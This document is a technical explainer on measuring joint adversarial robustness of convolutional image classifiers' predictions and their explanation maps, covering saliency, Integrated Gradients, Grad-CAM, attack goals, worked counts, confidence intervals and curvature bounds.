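# Testing whether a convolutional network's predictions and explanations are both robust to adversarial perturbation

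## Predictions, explanation maps and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "airplane". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass small pattern detectors over the image and combine the results into a score for each label. A user can also compute an explanation map, an array of numbers that measure how much each image location mattered to the network's score for one label. For instance, the map might show that the network relied on the grass in a photo and hardly at all on the cow. Both the label and the map can change when somebody alters the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. A robustness test makes such an alteration and compares the outputs before and after.

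### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across this input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, together with a constant $b$:

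$$Z(i,j)=b+\sum_{m}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}K(m,p,q)\,X(m,\,i+p,\,j+q)$$

Here $m$ runs over the input's channels (red, green and blue in the first layer), and $p$ and $q$ run over the kernel's rows and columns. A kernel with two weights, −1 and 1, side by side, gives zero wherever two neighbouring pixels are equal and a large value where a dark pixel has a bright one to its right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. The grid $Z$ that a kernel produces is a feature map, a record of where in the image one pattern occurs. A layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps, which are the next layer's input.

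Between the convolutions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value with zero, and max-pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) uses a typical small network, with six convolutional layers in three pairs, a max-pooling step after each pair, and then a dense classifier. Early layers respond to simple features like edges, and later layers respond to complex ones; *CNN Explainer* (2020) gives car headlights as an example of a complex feature.

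The last layer produces one number per class, the logit $S_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. The difference between logits and probabilities matters for explanations because a probability depends on all the logits, so $P_{\text{cat}}$ can rise when only $S_{\text{dog}}$ has fallen.

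### Perturbations within a budget

Write $x$ for the clean input and $x'=x+\delta$ for the perturbed input. An adversarial perturbation is a $\delta$ that somebody has chosen on purpose to alter the network's output. In the standard case the target is the label, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count the perturbation as successful if the highest-scoring class for $x+\delta$ is no longer the correct label $y$ and $\delta$ belongs to a set of allowed changes. The most common such set limits the largest change to any one pixel value, a quantity known as the ℓ∞ norm:

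$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The perturbation budget ε limits the change to each colour value separately, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. This budget therefore allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Croce and colleagues use 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, so a new label counts as a mistake. Staying correct under such changes is only a minimum, because an image can also be rotated or recoloured in ways that these budgets do not cover.

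Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under attack. In the strict definition, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly for every $\delta$ within the budget. Since $\delta=0$ is within the budget, strict robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Croce and colleagues point out that computing the strict form exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches within the budget for a damaging $\delta$, and count the images on which it fails. This count gives an upper bound, because a better attack may well succeed on some of those images. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. For this reason RobustBench, a public leaderboard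 of robust models, runs the same suite of four attacks, called AutoAttack, against every entry.

A network with no special training can lose all of its accuracy under attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each copy classified at least 91.57% of the clean test images correctly, but robust accuracy was 0% under attack with ε = 8/255.

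### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Adversarial training keeps the correct labels but replaces the images with attacked ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a problem with two nested parts:

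$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. The two steps alternate, with each batch of images perturbed to attack the current network and the weights then updated on the perturbed batch. If the worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could change its predicted label. The formula has no term for the explanation map.

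Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack and found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images. Later models do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates the 98 models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

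Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget and the attack used. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also worked on CIFAR-10 but trained with ε = 0.1, over three times the usual budget. They report that adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 4.8% to 54.3% while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The 54.3% is not directly comparable to the leaderboard's similar average because it comes from a different budget and a single type of attack.

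### Maps from gradients

The oldest of the maps in common use asks how the score for one class would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case of a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear. Close to a given image, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

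$$S_c(x+\delta)\approx S_c(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the derivative at some pixel is 3, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The saliency map is the absolute value of these derivatives,

$$M_c(x)=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

and for a colour image Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The computation needs one backward pass through the network, in which the chain rule carries the derivative from the class score back to the pixels.

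A gradient-based map can differentiate the probability $P_c$ instead of the logit, and the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either. The choice matters because the probability map for "cat" also highlights pixels whose only effect is to lower the score for "dog".

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a miniature network with one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, so the input plainly matters. But the function is flat beyond $x=1$, and at $x=2$ the derivative is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the derivatives along the straight line from a neutral baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one, to the actual image:

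$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the chosen class. In the miniature network, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(\bar{x})$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if it is part of a black ball that the network is classifying, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

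Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered apparently at random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives swing sharply over distances too small to see, and they proposed averaging the swings away. Their method adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a map each time and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+\eta_k),\qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

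"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. Both findings rest on visual inspection, since nobody has a correct map to compare with. For pixel values from 0 to 1, even the lower σ is about three times the 8/255 adversarial budget, so SmoothGrad averages over a much wider neighbourhood than the one an attacker may use.

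### Maps from feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and leaves the pixels alone. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a particular ending. Each final feature map $A^k$ collapses to a single number by summing or averaging over all its positions, and the logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these numbers with weights $w_k^c$. The same weights, applied before the collapse, give a map:

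$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c\,A^k(i,j)$$

If the network sums each feature map to a single number, and the constant term is left out, the values of the class activation map add up to the logit. The map therefore divides the class score among locations, and stretching it to the size of the image shows which regions contributed. The drawback is that the method requires the network to end in a particular way. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

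Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map, Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell and averages over the $Z$ cells. It then forms the weighted sum and cuts negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

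On a network with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to CAM's, so Grad-CAM extends CAM to other convolutional networks. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16, a widely used network of that period.

A case with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

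Suppose the derivatives of the "cat" logit with respect to the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average, 0.5, is the weight of $A^1$. For $A^2$ let the derivatives be −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, which average to −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1-0.2\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

and cutting the negative value leaves

$$L^{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

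Stretched over the image, this map marks the upper left quarter as the reason for "cat". The lower right quarter held evidence against "cat", but it looks the same in the finished map as the two quarters where neither pattern occurred, because the cut replaced its −0.4 with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included the cut because they wanted features with a positive influence on the class, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. The formula in Hahnemann and colleagues omits the cut and, read literally, would keep the −0.4.

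### One image, one perturbed copy

The basic comparison needs the label and the map for both the clean input and the perturbed input. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose a perturbation changes the two feature maps very slightly, but enough to switch some ReLUs on or off in the layers between these maps and the logit. The gradients can then change abruptly. Suppose the weight of $A^2$ becomes 0.3 while the weight of $A^1$ stays at 0.5. The Grad-CAM map for "cat" is now about 0.5 in the upper left and about 0.6 in the lower right, so its brightest cell has moved to the opposite corner, even though the label may still be "cat".

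Selvaraju and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on VGG-16, using a photograph of a dog and a cat. On the clean image, the network gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of 0.40. On the perturbed copy, it gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the probability of "boxer" dropped to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat, computed on the perturbed copy, still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but one printed example is weak evidence for that. The maps were also for classes that the network no longer predicted. They show that the network's internal features for dog and cat were still in place, but a user who wanted to know why the network predicted "airliner" would need the map for "airliner", which could look quite different.

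## What it means for predictions and explanations both to be robust

A researcher checks whether the label and the explanation map each change when a clean image is perturbed. The label has changed if the perturbed copy's label differs from the clean image's. The map's values nearly always shift a little, so the map counts as changed only if its distance from the clean image's map exceeds a threshold τ, which the researcher sets in advance.

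### Four possible outcomes

| Label | Map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | no failure |
| kept | changed | explanation failure |
| changed | changed | prediction failure |
| changed | kept | prediction failure, and the map gives no warning of it |

If a perturbation changes the explanation map but not the predicted label, a user gets two different reasons for the same answer to what looks like the same picture. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes the harm this can do. A bank's model may correctly reject a loan application but give the wrong reason, so the applicant cannot fix the actual problem. A correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation may lead to the wrong treatment.

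If a perturbation changes the label, the prediction has failed, but a change in the map need not be a further mistake. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that the two maps now explain different labels, one "dog" and the other "cat". A network that switches from "dog" to "cat" may well rely on different pixels, and a correct map would then have to change too. A score that penalised this change would penalise the map for being accurate. Explanation robustness therefore covers only perturbations that keep the label.

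A map that stays the same when the label changes is harder to judge. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, count this as a misinterpretation, along with a map that changes when the label stays the same. They found both in one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network by searching within a radius of 0.03 around each of 100 images for the worst case of each kind. The average correlation between the clean and perturbed maps was 0.02 in the worst cases where the label stayed the same, and 0.85 in those where it changed.

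An explanation map can be correct even if it stays the same when the predicted label changes. If a perturbation makes a network label a dog as a wolf, the animal's head may be the main evidence for both labels. The simplest rule is therefore to count the changed label as the failure and not score the map.

### Five attack goals

Attacks differ in the outcome they aim for. Noppel sorts them by whether the attacker wants to alter, preserve or ignore each of the two outputs, and Hahnemann and colleagues use the same scheme:

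| Attack | Label | Map | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | The label is not robust. |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | A wrong label can come with the usual map. |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | The map can change, whatever happens to the label. |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | The map can change while the label holds. |
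| Dual | alter | alter | A single perturbation can change both. |

Someone who preserves both outputs has attacked nothing, so that combination is missing.

The usual test of an explanation map is a prediction-preserving attack. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write it as two conditions: the maps of $x$ and $x'$ differ visibly, and the predictions are about the same. The attacker can try to move the map as far as possible from the clean one, or to turn it into a chosen picture, such as the square that Hahnemann and colleagues used. Only the attack without a target picture tests explanation robustness directly, because the map may still have moved a long way when an attacker fails to produce the target.

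The explanation-preserving attack is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect attacks by looking at the maps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried it out on time series in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. In one case they altered a heart recording so that the classifier's output changed from "normal" to "abnormal", while the explanation still concentrated on a stretch of the signal they had picked beforehand. They conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a robust decision. Their models and data differ from those used in image classification, but the correlation of 0.85 that Huang and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 suggests the same conclusion.

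An accuracy figure means little without the attack's goal. Hahnemann and colleagues report that robust accuracy approached 100% under prediction-preserving attacks for every defence they tested, including two whose accuracy stayed below 10% under prediction-only attacks. Prediction-preserving attacks produce high accuracy by design, because they push the network towards the correct label.

The goals also conflict. Noppel notes that requiring the map to stay the same when the label changes would help an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants that result. Requiring the map to change noticeably with the label would help a dual attacker who wants the map to change as much as possible. A test of joint robustness needs neither requirement because any change of label is a failure, whatever happens to the map.

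Published definitions differ on these points, often under the same name, so two papers can report "robust attributions" and have tested different things. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, found that authors use one phrase for different ideas of robustness. Noppel gives the example of "attributional robustness", which some authors use for a limit on how fast the map may change relative to the size of the perturbation. Others use it for a fixed limit on the map's change within a budget, which applies only while the label stays the same.

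### The definition for a single image

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the predicted label, $M(x)$ the explanation map for that label, and $D$ a distance between maps. An image is jointly robust if

$$\hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x)\quad\text{and}\quad D\big(M(x),M(x+\delta)\big)\le\tau\qquad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

A prediction is robust if no allowed perturbation δ changes the label. An explanation is robust if its map meets the condition on maps for every allowed δ that keeps the label. An image is jointly robust exactly when both its prediction and its explanation are robust. If the prediction is robust, every δ in the budget keeps the label, so the condition on the map applies to all of them.

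An image therefore fails if some δ within the budget changes the label, which is a successful prediction-only attack, or keeps the label but moves the map by more than τ, which is a successful prediction-preserving attack. If both attacks succeed, their perturbations may be quite different.

A dual attack, by contrast, succeeds only if the same δ changes both outputs. A low success rate for dual attacks is therefore weak evidence of joint robustness. If an attacker could change a network's label for every image, but only with perturbations that barely change the map, dual attacks would never succeed even though no image would be jointly robust.

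A successful attack of any kind, dual or not, proves that an image is not jointly robust. Prediction-only, explanation-preserving and dual attacks all change the label. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation map but not the label. A successful explanation-only attack is a prediction failure if the label changed and an explanation failure if it didn't. A researcher who has run several attacks can pool the results and count an image as jointly robust only if all of them failed.

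The definition also differs from vulnerability, which is the average distance between clean and attacked maps. Suppose an attack moves every map in a test set by 0.01 for one network, but for another it moves 5% of the maps by 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both networks have a vulnerability of 0.01, but with τ = 0.05 the first has no explanation failures and the second has them on 5% of images.

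A map that is always blank would pass the condition on $D$, so a separate check must show that the map still reflects what the network uses.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher takes 1,000 images that a network classifies correctly and runs a prediction-only attack and a prediction-preserving attack on each. The prediction-only attack changes the label of 450 images, and the prediction-preserving attack moves the map of 300 images beyond τ. Both attacks succeed on 200 images.

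| | Map holds | Map lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label holds | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Label lost | 250 | 200 | 450 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

In total, 450 + 300 − 200 = 550 images failed, since adding the two groups counts the 200 shared images twice. The remaining 450 images, or 45%, withstood both attacks.

Now suppose the researcher publishes only the two separate rates, 55% for labels and 70% for maps. A reader cannot recover the 45% from them. If all 300 images with lost maps were also among the 450 with lost labels, 55% would be jointly robust. If the two groups did not overlap at all, 750 images would fail and only 25% would be left. In general, with a share $p$ of images whose label holds and a share $e$ whose map holds, the joint share $j$ satisfies

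$$\max(0,\;p+e-1)\;\le\; j\;\le\;\min(p,e).$$

Multiplying the rates gives 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5%, which would be correct only if losing the label and losing the map were independent. In the example, the map attack succeeds on 44% of the images that lose their label but on 18% of those that keep it. The researcher therefore needs to save both results for every image and count the images that keep both their label and their map.

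For each of the 200 shared images, one perturbation changed the label and a different one changed the map, so these images are not dual successes either. If a dual attack succeeded on 150 of the 1,000 images, reporting 85% robustness would be correct for dual attacks but would overstate joint robustness by 40 percentage points.

### Which images to count

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states. A joint test should include the same requirement. Otherwise, a network would get credit for classifying a ship as a truck both on the clean image and under every perturbation.

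Joint robustness can be reported as a share of all images or of only those the network classifies correctly, and the choice can change which network ranks higher. Suppose network A classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and is jointly robust on 450 of them, while network B classifies 600 correctly and is jointly robust on 330. B scores higher as a share of correctly classified images (55% to 50%), but A scores higher as a share of all images (45% to 33%). B leads on the first measure because it leaves out the 400 images B got wrong, many of which were probably hard.

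To compare the networks fairly, a researcher can use only the images that all of them classify correctly, so that differences in the results cannot come from differences in image selection. However, the least accurate network limits the selection, so the shared set contains mostly easy images and the rates on it are likely to be higher than on the full test set. A report should therefore also give the size of the shared set, each network's clean accuracy, and the jointly robust share of all test images, counting every misclassified image as a failure.

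Clean accuracy is necessary because a network can gain stable maps by losing its ability to classify. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which measures the worst-case change in each image's map, warns that a model may reach its most robust maps only after its accuracy has fallen to random chance. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

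### Upper bounds and confidence intervals

The 45% in the worked example is only an upper bound, like robust accuracy measured under attack. A stronger attack on the labels or the maps could make more images fail, and no further attack can undo a failure.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack. Hahnemann and colleagues ran several versions of a dual attack on the same unprotected CIFAR-10 networks, with a square as the target map. One version pushed the prediction away from the correct label, which left 12.7% accuracy and brought 22.6% of the maps close enough to the square to count as fooled. Another pushed the prediction towards the most probable wrong label, which reduced accuracy to 0% and fooled 99.3% of the maps.

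*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for attacks on labels. The researcher modifies the defended network so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original network is no evidence of robustness. The same idea could work for explanation maps, using a network built so that some small perturbation is certain to change the map but not the label.

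A confidence interval deals with a different uncertainty, namely which images happened to be in the test. For a share of 45% among 1,000 randomly drawn images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{1000}}\approx 0.016,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 48%. With 100 images, the number that Huang and colleagues used, it would run from about 35% to 55%. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images it would be about one percentage point either side. The interval says nothing about stronger attacks, because it is an interval around the upper bound. It also leaves out the luck of training, since a second network with the same design but different random starting weights may score differently. Hahnemann and colleagues reported the average and the standard deviation over their three networks.

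When two networks are tested on the same images, the comparison should pair their results image by image. Suppose a second network is jointly robust on 480 of the 1,000 images, against 450 for the first. If the two samples were independent, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But if only the second network is jointly robust on 70 images and only the first on 40, the paired margin is about 2 points, and the difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Calculating the paired margin requires both networks' results for each image, which is another reason to save them.

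### Comparing inputs that the network itself treats as similar

All the tests above assume that two images with nearly equal pixel values should have similar maps. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues reject this assumption in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025). A map may change because the method that computes it is erratic, or because the network uses different evidence for the perturbed image. In the second case, the map is right and the network is fragile. An attack cannot distinguish these cases because it exploits the network's weaknesses. Kiourti and colleagues therefore want to measure a map method's robustness independently of the network's.

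They propose to compare an image with others that the network treats as similar. Write $S_y$ for the logit of the label predicted for the clean image. An input $x'$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|S_y(x)-S_y(x')|\le\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where κ and ρ are tolerances for the output and the input, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such inputs:

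$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2\big]$$

A low value means the map is stable. The similar inputs come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. A separate GAN is trained for each test image, using about 1,500 copies of that image. Extra terms in the training loss control the logit and favour the original label. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

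Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on three image datasets. For each, they trained one network properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. They then ranked several map methods by robustness. An older measure, which uses the largest change in the map among nearby inputs with the same label, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poor one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for each dataset.

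The objection behind the proposal is sound. Baniecki and Biecek also attribute the success of early attacks on maps to the vulnerability of the underlying network. But testing only perturbations that keep the label solves just part of the problem. A perturbation may leave the label at "cat" but lower its probability from 0.99 to 0.51, and a faithful map might well change too.

OSR has several weaknesses as a test of robustness to attack. One is that it is an average, which can hide a worst case almost completely. Huang and colleagues estimated how often uniformly random input perturbations keep an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's label but substantially change its map. The typical estimate was about one in 100 million, even though a deliberate search on the same network had reduced the correlation between maps to 0.02. They tested random perturbations rather than GAN-generated images, but an average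 over generated images can miss rare failures in the same way.

The outputs can also differ more than "similar" suggests. Kiourti and colleagues show images with a tolerance κ of 5 logits. If the logit of the predicted class fell by 5 and the others stayed the same, a probability of 0.999 would drop to about 0.87. As printed, the loss term for the logit becomes zero once the logit has fallen by κ or more, so it pushes the generated images away from the original output instead of keeping them within the tolerance. The GAN also has no fixed limit on the change in pixel values, so the generated images may exceed an attacker's perturbation budget.

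A constant ranking also does not prove that OSR measures the right thing, because a method that blurs its maps would look stable on both good and poor networks. In the experiments, SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, which measures how well a map's scores match the drop in the network's output when pixels are removed.

OSR is better suited to choosing between map methods for a given network than to testing joint robustness. The user of a classifier receives a label and a map from one particular network. If a small perturbation can change either, they are not jointly robust, whether the network or the map method caused the change.

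## Why an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

A function as simple as the larger of two numbers can keep its output while its gradient changes completely. A network can compute it with one ReLU:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Suppose the logit of the predicted class is $f = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two pixels. At the clean input (1.00, 0.99), the ReLU is on, so $f = x_1$. The output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Lowering the first pixel by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 gives (0.99, 1.00), which turns the ReLU off, so $f = x_2$. The output is still 1.00, but the gradient is now (0, 1), and all the importance has moved to the second pixel. Each pixel has changed by less than three steps on the scale from 0 to 255, well within the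 usual limit of eight.

Both maps give the slope correctly, but the slope doesn't reliably predict how the output responds to larger changes. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.99, because the second pixel is then the larger one.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem here. On the straight line from a black baseline (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), the first pixel is always larger, so the attributions are 1.00 and 0. For the perturbed input, they are 0 and 1.00. Many convolutional networks use this same function in their max-pooling steps.

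### Value, slope and curvature

The label depends on the values of the logits, while a saliency map depends on the slope of one logit. For a small perturbation δ of a smooth function $S$, the two change by about

$$S(x+\delta)-S(x)\approx\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ measures how fast the slope for pixel value $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses this approximation to explain why small perturbations can change a map so much.

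An attacker who wants to change the map but keep the label needs a δ that makes $H\delta$ large and $\nabla S\cdot\delta$ close to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and holding all ten logits constant to a first approximation imposes only ten conditions on how those values change, which leaves at least 3,062 independent directions in which to look for δ. The logits can also change, because the label stays the same as long as the same logit is the highest.

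The approximation needs care in a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Within each piece, a logit's Hessian is zero and its gradient is constant, so the gradient changes only at the boundaries between pieces, where a ReLU switches on or off. Maps of the probability can also change within a piece because the softmax is nonlinear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* uses the logarithm of the probability, which gives a ReLU network nonzero second derivatives.

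### A bound for one layer

For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on how far the map can move. Let $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $g$ is a smooth activation function. By the chain rule, the gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$. With $s=w\cdot x$ for the clean input and $s'=w\cdot x'$ for the perturbed one, the change in the map is

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|=|g'(s')-g'(s)|\,\|w\| .$$

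The mean-value theorem turns the difference in slopes into a second derivative: $g'(s')-g'(s)=g''(\xi)(s'-s)$ for some ξ between $s$ and $s'$. The remaining difference $s'-s$ equals $w\cdot(x'-x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size to $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Together these steps give

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\max|g''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

The weights affect the bound twice, by setting the length of the map and by determining how far the perturbation moves $s$, so doubling them quadruples the bound. The distance on the right is Euclidean, so an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 covers a distance of about 1.74, far more than the 0.031 allowed for each value.

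Bhusal and colleagues' bound for Integrated Gradients contains the same curvature factor and adds a term for the slope $g'$, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which the perturbation also changes.

The one-layer model shows the role of curvature, but it cannot reproduce the max example. All its gradients are multiples of $w$, so with an increasing activation function a perturbation can brighten or dim the whole map but cannot move importance from one pixel to another. Rescaling each map to sum to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, removes even the change in brightness. If $g$ is strictly increasing, a perturbation that leaves the output unchanged also leaves $s$, and therefore the map, unchanged. The max function does not have these restrictions because it combines two weight vectors, (0, 1) and (1, −1).

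Ghorbani and colleagues argue that, in two-layer networks, the perturbation direction that changes the explanation map most is generally not the one that changes the score most. They measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the fragility of a map can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction.

### From one layer to many

In a deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses this sum to analyse how noise affects the explanation maps of convolutional networks. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so switching one ReLU adds or removes every path through it.

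Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the curvature bound to fully connected networks with $L$ layers. They replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a parameter β:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big)$$

For large β its graph is almost the same as the ReLU's, and for small β the kink becomes a gentle bend. Its second derivative never exceeds β/4. The size of the Hessian then satisfies

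$$\|H\|\le\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W_l\|^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\|W_l\|\Big),$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Multiplying this bound by the length of a path from $x$ to $x'$ limits the change in the gradient. With one layer the formula reduces to the bound above.

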